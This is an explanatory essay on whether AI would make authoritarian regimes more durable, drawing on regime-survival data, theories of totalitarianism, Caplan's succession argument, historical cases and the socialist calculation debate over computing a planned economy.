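# Whether AI control of production and information makes an authoritarian regime more durable

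## What the question asks

Many authoritarian governments have fallen even though they controlled factories, newspapers and police forces. Some writers argue that a regime with good enough artificial intelligence (AI) would outlast its rivals. They say its ruler could plan production without markets, watch the whole population, keep officials loyal, and even generate the variety of ideas that freer societies get by letting people disagree. Others reply that AI leaves the old weaknesses of authoritarian rule in place or adds new ones.

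*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a page by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, briefly states the worry. It draws on a 2008 essay by the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that past totalitarian regimes ended because foreign armies defeated them or because a new leader loosened the system after the old one died or stepped down. Caplan thought that better surveillance, behavioural engineering or longer lives for leaders could make such regimes far more stable. He put the risk of perpetual totalitarianism over the next 1,000 years at 5%, based on personal judgement rather than a model. 80,000 Hours thinks the true figure is much lower. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted on the same page, expects automated monitoring of public places and the internet to help rulers, but adds that encrypted messages help rebels and that the two might stay in balance.

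These claims about how long a kind of regime lasts are hard to assess until it is clear which regimes they cover and what "lasting" means.

### Authoritarian, totalitarian and pluralistic regimes

An authoritarian regime is one whose people cannot remove their rulers through free and fair elections. A totalitarian regime is an authoritarian regime that also tries to direct the economy, public communication and private life. A pluralistic regime has several independent centres of political, economic and informational power, and voters can remove its rulers.

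The distinction between authoritarian and totalitarian rule comes from a 1964 article on Franco's Spain by the political scientist Juan Linz. Linz and Stepan, in *Modern Nondemocratic Regimes*, restate it along four dimensions: pluralism, ideology, mobilization and leadership. Under authoritarian rule in Linz's sense, businesses and social groups that predate the regime often keep considerable independence. The rulers have a mentality more than a worked-out ideology, they mostly don't mobilize the population, and the leader's power has limits that are formally vague but fairly predictable. A totalitarian regime has uprooted nearly all independent groups. It preaches a utopia it claims it can reach, makes people join official organisations, and has a leader whose power has no defined limits. Linz treated these as separate types, so his "authoritarian" is narrower than the definition above,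 which counts totalitarian rule as an extreme form of authoritarian rule.

Few countries have stayed at that extreme for long. Linz and Stepan examined Freedom House's yearly ratings of 167 countries from 1978 to 1987. Of the 125 they did not count as democracies, only nine got the worst possible score for both political rights and civil liberties every year. Many Soviet-type regimes had by then drifted into what Linz and Stepan call post-totalitarianism. In mature post-totalitarian regimes, the official party kept its leading role, but an underground press, opposition groups and partial market experiments emerged. The argument about AI mostly concerns regimes that control both production and information, but the statistics on how long regimes survive come mostly from regimes that never fully controlled either.

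### What counts as lasting

Regime durability is how long the basic rules about who may rule survive, which is different from how long a leader stays in office. When Islamic extremists assassinated the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat, Hosni Mubarak, a member of the same inner circle, succeeded him and the regime continued. In Iran, the regime ended when the Shah fell in 1979. Clerics arrested most of the old elite still in the country and chose leaders by new rules, creating a new regime with no democracy in between.

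Both examples come from *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, who built a data set of 280 authoritarian regimes between 1946 and 2010 partly to stop researchers from confusing these things. In one of the lists of leaders they used, authoritarian leaders last an average of about seven years before being ousted, half the average life of a regime. The opposite mistake is to count the whole time a country goes without democracy, which political scientists call an autocratic spell. More than half of the breakdowns in the data led to another autocracy, so one spell can include several regimes. By one common measure, the median spell lasts 28 years and the median regime 14.

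The claim that AI would keep an authoritarian regime in power could mean that AI protects the current ruler, that it helps the regime's rules outlast him, or that it keeps the country undemocratic even as one regime replaces another. Evidence for one of these does not necessarily support the others.

The absence of protest is also a poor measure of durability. Czechoslovakia's party-state kept nearly all of its controls in place from 1977 to 1989 and then collapsed. By contrast, about two-thirds of the autocracies in the Middle East and North Africa were still in power after the Arab Spring protests when Geddes and colleagues wrote in 2014. The ability to recover from shocks is closer to durability but not the same. How long a regime lasts also depends on the shocks it faces, so a fragile regime can last for decades without any, while a resilient one can fall early after a series of wars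 and recessions. AI might reduce the number of shocks or the chance that a given shock brings down the regime, and a regime's long survival alone does not show which has happened.

A pluralistic regime may be very durable even though it changes governments often. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018), which covers more than 1,900 regimes of every kind from 1789 to 2016, does not count a government's defeat in a free and fair election as a regime change.

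The threshold for a "change of rules" is a matter of judgement, and it greatly affects the number and length of regimes. Geddes and colleagues treat Iran from 1925 to 1979 as a single regime. Djuve and colleagues split it into three, with breaks at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953. For the country-years that both data sets cover, Geddes and colleagues count 487 regimes and democratic episodes, while Djuve and colleagues count 925. Any claim that AI would double a regime's life therefore has to use the same threshold for regimes with and without AI.

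### How regimes end, and how long they last

Authoritarian regimes end in five main ways:

- A coup, in which officers or other insiders seize power.
- A revolt, whether a mass uprising or an armed insurgency.
- Defeat in war, when a foreign power removes the rulers.
- A failed succession, when the leader dies or leaves and the ruling group cannot hold the system together under anyone else.
- Reform from above, when the rulers change the rules themselves, sometimes further than they meant to.

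Rulers also occasionally lose an election they allowed and let the winner take office. The categories overlap, since a failed succession may be recorded as a coup or as a reform, depending on who settles it.

Coups and changes guided by the rulers themselves are the most common ways regimes end in Djuve and colleagues' data. Better surveillance of the public would therefore not necessarily make a regime last much longer, since the people who carry out coups and reforms already work for it. However, coups that end regimes have become much rarer since their peak in the 1960s and 1970s, while uprisings grew more frequent in the decade before 2016.

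How long a regime lasts depends heavily on who holds power inside it, as the figures from Geddes and colleagues show.

| Type of regime | Who controls policy, appointments and the security forces | Typical duration |
|---|---|---|
| Military | A group of officers who can constrain the leader | Median of 8 years |
| Personalist | One dictator, in uniform or out of it | Median of 8 years |
| Dominant-party | A ruling party | Similar to that of autocratic spells, whose median is 23 years |
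| Monarchy | A royal family | Similar to that of autocratic spells, whose median is 23 years |
| All authoritarian regimes | | Median of 14 years |

About 13% of military regimes fail in any given year, compared with about 2% of monarchies. The military figure is a little surprising, because these governments control the weapons. *Military Rule* (Geddes, Frantz and Wright, 2014) reports that military regimes survive less long than either democracies or other kinds of autocracy, and that most of the people who oust their leaders are fellow officers. Regimes whose military founders later created a civilian party lasted on average three times as long as those without a party, though some of that gap may reflect the kind of leader who can build one. Even so, a monopoly of force has not been enough to keep military regimes in power, which counts against any argument that AI would make a regime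 more durable through force alone.

### Adding up the risks

A regime's hazard is the probability that it ends in a particular year, given that it has lasted until then. If the hazard is *h* every year, the regime's expected life is 1/*h* years, and its chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *h*)^*n*.

A hypothetical regime faces a 2% risk of a coup each year, and a 1% risk each of revolt, defeat in war and reform from above. (Failed successions count under coup or reform.) These numbers are only illustrative. The risks sum to 5% a year, so the regime's expected life is 1/0.05, or 20 years.

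If AI ended popular revolt completely, which is a lot to expect of any technology, the hazard would drop to 4% and the regime's expected life would rise by five years, to 25. If AI also halved the risk of a coup, the hazard would drop to 3% and the expected life would rise to about 33 years.

The risks that AI doesn't reduce limit how long the regime can expect to last. If war and reform each still have a 1% chance of ending it every year, its expected lifetime is at most 50 years, however good its secret police. Lock-in, in which a set of rulers, rules or goals becomes very hard to change for a very long time, would require a much larger fall in risk. Cutting the annual hazard from 5% to 3% raises the chance of lasting a century from about 0.6% to only about 5%. For an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, the total hazard would have to fall to about 0.07% a year, roughly a seventieth of its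 starting level, so everything that could end the regime would have to become rare at the same time.

The example depends on three assumptions, any of which could be false: that hazards are constant, that they are independent of one another, and that AI raises none of them.

In reality, regime breakdowns come in waves. Djuve and colleagues find that between 1% and 5% of regimes broke down each year from 1880 to the First World War, but about 20% did in 1848, a year of revolutions. An invented rate of 5% a year is therefore not absurd, but a regime may face long calm stretches and then a year in which its neighbours are falling too.

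The risks are also not independent. A large revolt can prompt the army to step in, which is why Djuve and colleagues let their coders record several causes for one breakdown. If revolts set off some coups, eliminating revolts also prevents those coups, and the gain is larger than five years.

The result depends most on the assumption that AI raises no hazard. If the system that eliminates revolt also adds one percentage point of new risk, for example because the few people who run it can turn it against the ruler, the hazard returns to 5% and the regime is no more durable than before.

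### The argument in four premises

Set out in steps, the case for a more durable authoritarianism runs like this:

1. Earlier authoritarian regimes fell because they lacked coordination, true information, diversity and reliable loyalty.
2. AI can supply these things.
3. AI adds no new weakness of equal size.
4. Pluralistic regimes gain less from AI than authoritarian ones do.

"Diversity" means the presence of independently formed ideas, methods and judgements that people can try out and compare.

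Premise 4 is necessary for the claim that authoritarian regimes will outlast their rivals, but not for the claim that they will last longer than they used to. A technology that made every kind of government equally more durable would not change which kind lasts longest.

Premise 1 is a claim about causes, but the data sets mostly record events. They record that a regime ended in a coup, but not whether the officers acted because the economy was failing, the ruler had misjudged them, or they wanted his job. The premise also doesn't fit defeat in war well. A regime with a well-run economy, honest reports and loyal generals could still lose to a larger coalition. Caplan thought defeat in war was one of the two endings that mattered most for totalitarian states.

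Premises 2 and 3 can each be partly true. For example, AI might supply loyalty but not diversity, which would reduce some hazards to a regime and leave others unchanged. The effect on durability would then depend on which hazards had been ending regimes. It therefore makes sense to test planning, information, repression, diversity and loyalty separately before assessing their combined effect.

The answer also depends on which kind of AI is meant. *Democratization in the age of artificial intelligence* (2024), the introduction to a special issue of the journal *Democratization*, covers existing AI, particularly deep learning, the method behind face recognition and social media feeds. It argues that the real novelty is the automatic tailoring of decisions, predictions and content to each person, which gives autocracies a cheaper and less conspicuous means of control. It also rejects the question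 of whether AI "strengthens" or "weakens" democracy as too narrow, because AI changes companies, citizens and states in different ways at once. That is reasonable for politics in general, but durability is a narrower matter, and it depends on whether these effects together raise or lower the hazard that a regime ends.

Present AI systems can already sort faces and filter posts, so evidence about them bears directly on surveillance and censorship. The boldest claims are that a state could use AI to plan a whole economy, do without most of its officials, or produce its own supply of dissenting ideas. These claims depend on transformative AI, which would be able to do nearly all the cognitive work that people do, and evidence about present systems can support them only by extrapolation.

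The historical statistics are little help with either kind. Geddes and colleagues' data stop in 2010, two years before the breakthroughs in deep learning began. The years since then are too few to settle much, because a regime with the hypothetical 5% annual hazard would have had a roughly even chance of surviving from 2012 to 2026 without AI.

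## Why past totalitarian regimes lasted or fell

The argument that AI would make authoritarian regimes more durable starts from the claim that earlier regimes fell because they lacked coordination, true information, diversity and reliable loyalty. The best-known theories of totalitarian rule mostly emphasize other factors.

### What held them together

*Why Should We Care about Totalitarianism?* recounts that the word "totalitarian" spread in the 1930s, when outside observers wanted to describe what was new about the regimes of Mussolini, Stalin and Hitler. In *Totalitarian Dictatorship and Autocracy* (1956), the political scientists Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski defined a totalitarian regime by six features: an official ideology covering all of life, a single mass party under one leader, police terror, a monopoly of mass communication, a monopoly of weapons, and central direction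 of the economy.

Friedrich and Brzezinski drew up their list of six traits to identify totalitarian regimes, and it explains little about how long they last. Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union both had all six, yet the Nazis ruled for 12 years and the Soviet communists for 74. AI could tighten the monopoly of communication and make central direction less clumsy, but the list gives little reason to expect that this would keep a regime in power longer. Friedrich and Brzezinski also expected totalitarian regimes to become more total over time, and published that forecast in the year Khrushchev denounced Stalin. Some historians doubt that control was ever as complete as the list suggests. Richard Overy, quoted in *Rethinking Totalitarian Ideology*, dismissed the idea of leaders with unlimited power as a "political-science fantasy". If he is right, AI might give a ruler more control than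 any earlier ruler had, and earlier regimes would be a poor guide to how long such a regime would last.

Hannah Arendt argued in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951) that terror breaks the ties between people, so that each person faces the state alone and nobody can organise against it. An ideology that claims to explain everything then takes the place of shared experience. The regime also has to keep up its purges, campaigns and conquests, because once it settles down it becomes an ordinary dictatorship. By 1966 Arendt thought the Soviet Union had become one.

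Automated monitoring could isolate people from one another with far less killing than Stalin needed. But Arendt thought constant movement was essential to totalitarianism, so a calm, efficient police state would no longer be totalitarian in her sense. That constant movement is also dangerous for the rulers. The Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's people in four years, as 80,000 Hours notes, and then lost power to a foreign army, against which better surveillance at home would not have helped much.

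Neither theory explains why the Soviet Union lasted six times as long as Nazi Germany. In *Revolution and Dictatorship*, the political scientists Levitsky and Way (2022) offer an explanation based on comparing regimes that came out of revolutions with regimes that did not. A movement that takes power through a violent social revolution attacks landowners, churches and the old army, and they fight back, often with foreign help. The resulting war destroys some of the new regimes, as it did in Afghanistan and Cambodia. Years of fighting leave the surviving regimes with a cohesive elite, loyal soldiers, police and security services, and no rival organisations. They are then much less vulnerable to elite splits, coups and mass protest. As Ryan (2025) summarises the claim in *To the Reckless, the Spoils*, regimes born of revolution are more likely to endure than those born of a coup or an election.

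The Soviet Union lasted 74 years, and Levitsky and Way count 85 for the regime of Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party and more than six decades each for China, Cuba and Vietnam. Only a few Persian Gulf monarchies match them. In an earlier paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The durability of violent revolution* (2020), Lachapelle, Levitsky, Way and Casey write that such regimes lasted more than half a century despite poor economic performance and large policy failures. Their survival without good planning weakens the case that AI control of production would make a regime more durable. Levitsky and Way even see the recklessness of these regimes as a direct cause of their durability, according to Democracy Paradox's *Why Social Revolutions Produce Durable Authoritarianism* (2022).

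Selection may explain part of the pattern. If early wars eliminate the weaker revolutionary regimes, the survivors will look strong even if the fighting did not strengthen them. The Mexican regime is also evidence against a simple link between total control and durability, since it left much of the economy in private hands and still outlasted the Soviet regime.

If Levitsky and Way are right, a regime's durability depends most on the loyalty of a generation of officials who fought a civil war together, which AI cannot create. But AI might make that loyalty less necessary by taking over some of the work of soldiers and police.

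### Caplan's argument

Revolutionary cohesion fades as the people who fought the revolution die, and Bryan Caplan's argument is about what happens next. He made it in his 2008 essay *The totalitarian threat*, and published parts of it earlier on the economics website Econlib (2005). It has five steps:

1. The main totalitarian regimes did not last long, but this may have been luck and not something inherent in them.
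2. Those that escaped defeat in war softened under new leaders, so succession is the key to a long life.
3. New leaders soften the system because they have lost faith in it, and contact with freer and richer countries feeds that loss.
4. A regime cannot simply seal off its future leaders, because it would fall dangerously behind its rivals.
5. The cause of softening would disappear if no free rivals were left, or if technology kept doubters from reaching the top.

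Caplan's 5% estimate, as he explains on Econlib, is the probability that a totalitarian world government emerges in the next thousand years and then lasts for a thousand years or more. Even if such a government were certain to emerge, a 5% chance of lasting that long would imply an annual risk of collapse of about 0.3% (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05). Monarchies, by comparison, have failed at about 2% a year since 1946. The less likely such a government is to emerge, the lower its annual risk would have to be for the estimate to hold.

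These regimes can seem short-lived if one counts only the period of extreme control, as Caplan does. In the Soviet Union that period was fairly short. The philosopher Leszek Kołakowski, also quoted in *Rethinking Totalitarian Ideology*, thought the regime's totalitarian character grew almost without a break from 1924 to 1953. But the Communist Party then ruled for another 38 years, and its full 74 years in power are about five times the median for authoritarian regimes. A regime can soften without falling, so a technology that prevented softening would keep a regime cruel but would not necessarily keep it in power for longer.

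Caplan (2010) argues that softening did eventually bring down the Soviet regime. In his view, the regime was most stable when its elite behaved worst, and Gorbachev's generation was not ruthless enough to hold on. He writes that Stalin, in Gorbachev's place, would have murdered a few million people and stayed in power. Readers of the post objected that mass murder would have left the country just as poor, and asked how a system that is supposed to select for ruthlessness had promoted Gorbachev at all. The argument is also in some tension with Caplan's 2008 essay, where he says that only a small fraction of totalitarian brutality was necessary to retain power and that most of it served to remake human nature. The two positions are compatible if a regime can safely give up most of its violence but must stay willing to shoot when people challenge it.

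**Why successors lose faith** matters a good deal for the role of technology. In *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, a Bet On It post on Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, Caplan argues that revolutions select for bloodthirsty true believers, but a stable regime attracts "slightly squeamish risk-averse opportunists", who vastly outnumber the believers after two generations. One of his readers proposed another mechanism, in which a dictator gets rid of anyone nearly as ruthless as himself, so the people left when he dies are milder. Both processes would operate even in a world without free countries, so removing those countries would not be enough to stop regimes from softening.

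The evidence on foreign contact is mixed, and contact is one influence among several. Aleksandr Yakovlev, who did much to design Gorbachev's opening of the Soviet press, had studied at Columbia University and spent ten years as ambassador to Canada. His career fits Caplan's 2008 argument. But Kim Jong Un reportedly went to school in Switzerland, and he has not softened North Korea. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Part 6*, Caplan doubts Orwell's suggestion that letting citizens meet foreigners would seriously endanger the system, and blames the ban on paranoid leaders. This is consistent with his 2008 argument, which concerns future leaders rather than ordinary citizens.

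A world with no free rivals would remove the tempting comparison with freer countries and, if one government ruled everywhere, the risk of defeat by another state. But a world government would also face no foreign military threats, and Levitsky and Way trace the cohesion of revolutionary elites to such threats. A reader of Caplan's 2005 post made a similar point, that a would-be world despot would lack the external enemy whom dictators use to justify extraordinary powers. It isn't clear whether having no rivals would strengthen a regime more than it weakened it.

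AI might weaken Caplan's fourth step even without a world government. If AI systems could track and reproduce foreign science, a regime could keep up with its rivals while sending far fewer of its people abroad. That would require much more capable systems than surveillance does, and it would help only if the ideas that came with the science did not influence the people using it.

**Technology that filters successors** is the part of the argument closest to current worries about AI. In a passage he reprinted in Bet On It's *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom*, Caplan imagined a regime that bars people with a genetic predisposition to critical thinking from the party, or breeds loyal citizens, until "closet skeptics" have almost no chance of reaching the top. 80,000 Hours suggests that better lie detection, perhaps using machine learning, could have the same effect by exposing officials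 who are not true believers.

Gorbachev would have been hard for any such filter to catch. He took office as a believer who called himself a follower of Lenin and said he wanted to make socialism work, so he might well have passed a test of sincere belief. To stop him, a filter would have had to measure something else, such as his willingness to order a massacre in circumstances nobody had yet imagined. The old men of the Politburo had known him for years and did not foresee how he would act.

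A regime could also avoid succession by keeping its ruler alive, but attempts to do this have not gone well so far. Nursultan Nazarbayev, who ruled Kazakhstan for decades, spent millions of dollars of state money on life extension, which reportedly produced a yogurt drink. 80,000 Hours takes more seriously the possibility that a dictator could put an AI system in charge of the army and police, with instructions to pursue his goals after his death and error correction to keep those goals from changing.

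An evolutionary psychologist argued in *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, that no species that reproduces can stay under the same social conditions forever. People whose traits helped them resist or exploit the system would have more children, and the rulers' descendants would drift away from the founder's aims. An AI ruler with fixed goals would become an easy target for its subjects' countermeasures. An AI that could adapt its goals might stay ahead of those countermeasures, but the regime would then no longer be the same.

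Other participants replied that technology changes much faster than people evolve. They suggested that a regime might engineer docile subjects or take control of reproduction, and that surveillance might keep it ahead of its people however they changed. One participant compared such a regime to multicellular organisms, which have kept their own cells from rebelling for hundreds of millions of years.

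The dilemma about fixed and adaptable goals does not depend on biology, since any ruler that cannot revise its methods is vulnerable to people who can. The evolutionary part of the argument matters only over very long periods. The psychologist asked about more than a hundred generations, or over 2,000 years, and a regime could last several centuries without testing that part.

80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. It multiplies the probabilities that a totalitarian regime will arise, that it will dominate a large part of the world, and that it will then entrench itself against outside competition, internal resistance and succession problems. All three probabilities are uncertain, so the estimate is not very reliable.

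### Germany, North Korea, China and the Soviet Union

The histories of four regimes do not follow the order we would expect if bad planning and false information had brought these regimes down. In that case, the regimes that suffered most from these problems should have fallen first.

Nazi Germany fell because Allied armies occupied it. Its internal controls held almost to the end. When officers tried and failed to kill Hitler in July 1944, no general revolt followed. Hitler never had a successor who could soften the system, so the case provides no evidence about succession, the main problem Caplan identifies.

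Accurate advice helps a ruler avoid defeat only if he is willing to give up the war. Hitler went to war with bad information. In June 1942, a Finnish sound engineer secretly recorded him telling Finland's commander, Mannerheim, that he would not have believed anyone who said the Soviet Union had 35,000 tanks, but that he would have invaded anyway. Better planning might have given Germany more weapons and a longer war, but it probably would not have made up for fighting the United States, the Soviet Union and the British Empire at once.

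North Korea has had nearly all the weaknesses in the premise and has survived. Its economy broke down in the 1990s, and the famine that followed killed hundreds of thousands of people, perhaps many more. The Kim family kept power throughout, passing it from father to son in 1994, as the famine was beginning, and again in 2011. The historian Fyodor Tertitskiy, interviewed in El Podcast's *How North Korea's Dictatorship Endures*, attributes the regime's survival to isolation, terror, incentives for the elite and nuclear deterrence. Of the four things in the premise, only loyalty obviously fits that explanation. The regime has also tolerated a large black market, so it survived partly by controlling production less than it claimed to.

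North Korea fits Caplan's argument in one respect, since it sealed itself off and fell far behind the South. But nuclear weapons have made falling behind less dangerous than he assumed. His readers disagreed about whether family rule helps a regime last. One thought it lets a dictator choose and train an equally brutal heir, while another replied that a family is a small pool of talent and that sons tend to be less exceptional than their fathers. Caplan expects hereditary dictators to be the most likely to give up power peacefully. The Kims have not done so, but a single family is weak evidence against his view.

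Within a few years of Mao's death in 1976, Deng Xiaoping was bringing markets to China and letting people live fairly normal lives. Caplan counts this as the end of a totalitarian regime, but by the definition of durability used here, the regime survived, because the same party still decides who may rule. The party has now done so for 77 years, longer than the Soviet communists did.

Mao's own failures did much to discredit his methods. Better information might have shortened the famine of 1959 to 1961, when local officials reported harvests that did not exist. But when his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, told him in 1959 that the policy was going wrong, Mao purged Peng. He could have ignored accurate reports from a computer just as easily. Caplan suggests that Deng may have lost his revolutionary faith when Red Guards crippled his son. If so, the change was caused by terror at home rather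 than the sight of richer countries.

Someone like Deng was not bound to win. In Democracy Paradox's *Deng Xiaoping is Not Who You Think He is* (2023), an interview about his book on the successions to Stalin and Mao, Joseph Torigian argues that prestige, manoeuvring and coercion decided both struggles more than policy did. The Soviet and Chinese regimes both survived these struggles, although one contributor to an Econlib discussion of Orwell expected such factional fights to destabilise most totalitarian regimes.

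The Chinese party then became more durable while giving up much of the control over production that AI would supposedly perfect. Gallagher and Hanson use China to criticise selectorate theory, which holds that rulers who depend on a small group will look after that group and neglect everyone else. The theory predicts that communist regimes will resemble North Korea, but China and Vietnam combined repression with economic growth. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion, the evolutionary psychologist called the Chinese party more flexible than most liberal democracies. Another participant objected that its claim to unlimited power had never changed, and that its adaptations had put its people through famines and purges. Both descriptions fit a regime that changes its policies but keeps its rules about who may govern.

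The premise that failures of planning and information undermine totalitarian regimes fits the Soviet Union best, but only in its last years. Khrushchev and his colleagues ended the mass terror after 1953 more because they had lived in fear of Stalin themselves than to correct such failures. Deutscher (1965) thought that Khrushchev's generation was taking revenge on the dead Stalin for years of humiliation, and that it could do so only because the country also needed the change. Officials have a strong interest in ending a terror that may kill them next, and better data would not have removed that interest.

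The Soviet economy had been slowing for years when Gorbachev took office in 1985, and he would have had less reason to change anything if planning had worked better. But a slow economy did not force him to relax censorship, hold contested elections or let the governments of Eastern Europe fall. Cuba and North Korea went through much worse economic crises in the 1990s, and their leaders chose differently. Anderson's *By Whose Authority?* dates the start of the Soviet collapse to Estonia's declaration of sovereignty in November 1988, three years into Gorbachev's reforms.

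Better information might have saved the regime at this point. Caplan thinks Gorbachev didn't realise how big a risk he was taking until only mass murder could have kept him in power, and an accurate forecast of what free speech would do in the Baltic republics might have stopped him. But accurate figures on how far the country had fallen behind would have strengthened the case for reform.

More reliable loyalty might not have saved the Soviet regime either. In August 1991, the head of the KGB security service and the minister of defence were among those who attempted a coup to stop Gorbachev's reforms. They put him under house arrest, but the coup failed within three days, partly because some of their own troops refused to attack. If AI had made the security services perfectly loyal to Gorbachev, it would have protected him from the people who were trying to save the regime.

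## Whether AI can run a planned economy

Soviet planners left Gorbachev a slowing economy, but Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese internet company Alibaba, thinks future planners could do better. *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible* (Conversable Economist, 2023) quotes his prediction that planning will grow over three decades because big data and AI may let planners find "the invisible hand of the market".

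A planner has to compute a plan in which each factory's output meets the needs of the others. That first requires gathering knowledge, much of which has never reached the centre. The people who send reports and carry out orders also have to be honest and work hard, even when they would gain by cheating. Faster computers help with the computing, but it is much less clear whether AI helps to gather the knowledge or to keep people honest and hard-working.

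### Mises, Lange and Hayek

The dispute began in 1920 with the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises. *Calculation, Complexity And Planning* (Cottrell and Cockshott, 1993) reconstructs his argument, though it defends planning. Mises granted that a farmer living alone can judge whether to spend more time on cattle or on hunting, because few steps separate the work from the food. But a railway, he argued, takes steel, land, machines and many kinds of labour, all of which have other uses, and no one can keep track of all those uses without a common unit of cost. Market prices provide that unit, but machines and land only have market prices if different owners trade them. A state that owns everything therefore cannot tell which way of building the railway is cheapest.

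The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that a planning board could set the prices itself. It would raise the price of anything in short supply, lower the price of anything in surplus, and repeat until supply matched demand. In an essay published in 1967, after his death, he wrote that a computer could solve the equations directly in less than a second, and he called the market a computing device of the pre-electronic age.

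Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* describes the knowledge problem, which is the difficulty of getting the numbers for those equations. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) summarises Hayek as saying that no single mind ever has all the data a rational plan needs, and that many of these data concern particular circumstances of time and place. For example, a shipper knows that a certain boat will sail half empty next week. He may never write this down, and the information will be worthless in a fortnight. Prices let him use what he knows without reporting it to anyone.

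Economists disagree about who won the socialist calculation debate. Cottrell and Cockshott describe a post-war consensus that Lange had refuted Mises, and a later view, developed most fully by Don Lavoie, that the two sides were addressing different questions. On this later view, Lange had shown how an economy could reach equilibrium if tastes and techniques stayed the same, while Mises and Hayek were asking how it adapts when they keep changing. If Lavoie is right, faster computers don't help, because nobody can write down the equations to be solved. Cottrell and Cockshott reject both accounts. They think computation was a real obstacle but technology has removed it.

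### How long a plan takes to compute

Their planner starts with a list of final goods, *d*, and a table, *A*, of how much of each product goes into making every other product. Total output *x* has to cover both uses, so *x* = *Ax* + *d*, and the planner solves for *x*. The Soviet economy had roughly 10 million distinct products. The standard method takes about *n*³ steps for *n* products, or 10²¹ steps here, which would take a mid-1980s supercomputer about 1.5 million years. A method of repeated approximation would take about three years. But most of the table is empty, because a typical product has perhaps a hundred direct inputs, and a program that skips the empty cells would finish in about 17 minutes.

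Other estimates are just as encouraging. Cockshott's *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* describes a balancing algorithm whose running time grows only slightly faster than the number of products. Samothrakis's *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020) calls it trivial to plan 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final goods on ordinary hardware.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi got a far worse answer because he set the computer a harder task. A balanced plan ensures that there is enough steel for the tractors, but some other mix of methods might produce more tractors from the same steel. To find the best mix, a planner can use linear programming, which the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed for this purpose. Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, gives the best guaranteed running time as proportional to

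(*m* + *n*)^(3/2) × *n*² × log(1/ε),

where *n* is the number of quantities to choose, *m* is the number of constraints and ε is the error the planner will accept. If *m* grows along with *n*, the time grows roughly as *n*^3.5.

Shalizi generously assumes that a computer could plan 12 million products in one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the planner has to treat the same coat in two cities as two products. With 1,000 locations, there are 12 billion quantities to choose. The computing time rises by a factor of 1,000^3.5, or about 30 billion, so a single plan takes roughly a thousand years. Accepting a rougher answer saves very little time. Fixed costs make planning even harder, since a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and fuel however few people are on it, and there is no fast general method for problems with such costs.

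Cottrell and Cockshott could be right about balancing a plan and Shalizi about optimising one. Shalizi's estimate of a thousand years is also less of an obstacle than it sounds. It assumes a desktop computer, and his formula gives an upper limit for any problem of that size, including ones much more complex than a real economy. He estimated that computers a thousand times faster could finish the plan in under a year. A government with large data centres might reach that speed, but the plan could still be up to a year out of date when it was finished.

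The dispute also covers how long computers would take to allocate consumer goods. In 2013 the economist Lucas Engelhardt estimated that the world's 500 fastest supercomputers would need 10.5 quintillion years to distribute 80,000 goods among six billion people with different tastes. Cottrell answered in 2021 that a better algorithm could do it in about five minutes on a machine much slower than the best then available. In *Revisiting the Computation Problem* (2023), Cwik and Engelhardt accept that the 2013 algorithm was a poor choice, but object that Cottrell treated every good separately, as if a baseball bat were equally useful with or without a ball. If every pair of goods can interact, calculating each person's satisfaction takes about 3*m*² operations for *m* goods, compared with 4*m* in Cottrell's version.

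For 80,000 goods, that correction multiplies the work by about 60,000. Cottrell's five-minute calculation would then take about seven months on his machine, or roughly five hours on the fastest supercomputer of 2023, so the correction alone doesn't refute his argument. Cwik and Engelhardt still conclude that supercomputers are inadequate, because the real number of goods is much larger and the electricity would run out. With 12 million goods, the calculation would take about 13 years on the same supercomputer.

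Cottrell also thought the test unfair, since no market maximises everyone's satisfaction either. An authoritarian planner can make the task easier by ignoring most of what people want. He needs enough food, power and weapons, and may want no more than a balanced plan. So a lack of computing power probably won't stop a future regime from planning in this limited sense.

A dictator still needs a goal. A computer can't choose between two workable plans until someone has decided the relative values of millions of goods, such as how many towels a nappy is worth. Shalizi points out that a dictator is one person with no real preferences about most of them, so he has to leave the details to his officials, who will settle them by bargaining and favouritism. AI might do better by working out the relative values from a few general instructions. But the ruler could check only a tiny part of the result,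 and he would have to trust whoever built the system.

It is also unclear whether even a fully automated economy should be run centrally. Kantorovich's method produces a "shadow price" for each scarce resource, which is how much total output would rise with one more unit of it. With those prices, each factory can make its own decisions. McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, notes the irony that Kantorovich, whose method planners can use, is also generally credited with showing that decentralised production by competing agents is the most efficient. A state might own every factory and still let its AI managers trade with one another. But Shalizi writes that, as far as anyone knows, finding the best prices is as hard as finding the best plan, so this would not spare the state the computation.

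Simulations have not settled whether planners or markets do better. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compared a simulated planner with simulated markets in artificial economies with 150 sectors. The planner's average welfare loss was 0.10, against 0.31 for an ordinary market and 0.27 for one with extra arbitrage and hedging. Fernández Salguero warns against reading much into this result. In the market version of a representative economy, about 41% of sectors had no firm. Only the planner could use the table of inputs, and the program set the planner's violations of rights to zero.

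### Moving local knowledge to headquarters

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) makes the most developed argument that AI weakens Hayek's case. It uses a model of a firm with one headquarters and several local managers, such as a chain of cafés, to analyze who should own the assets.

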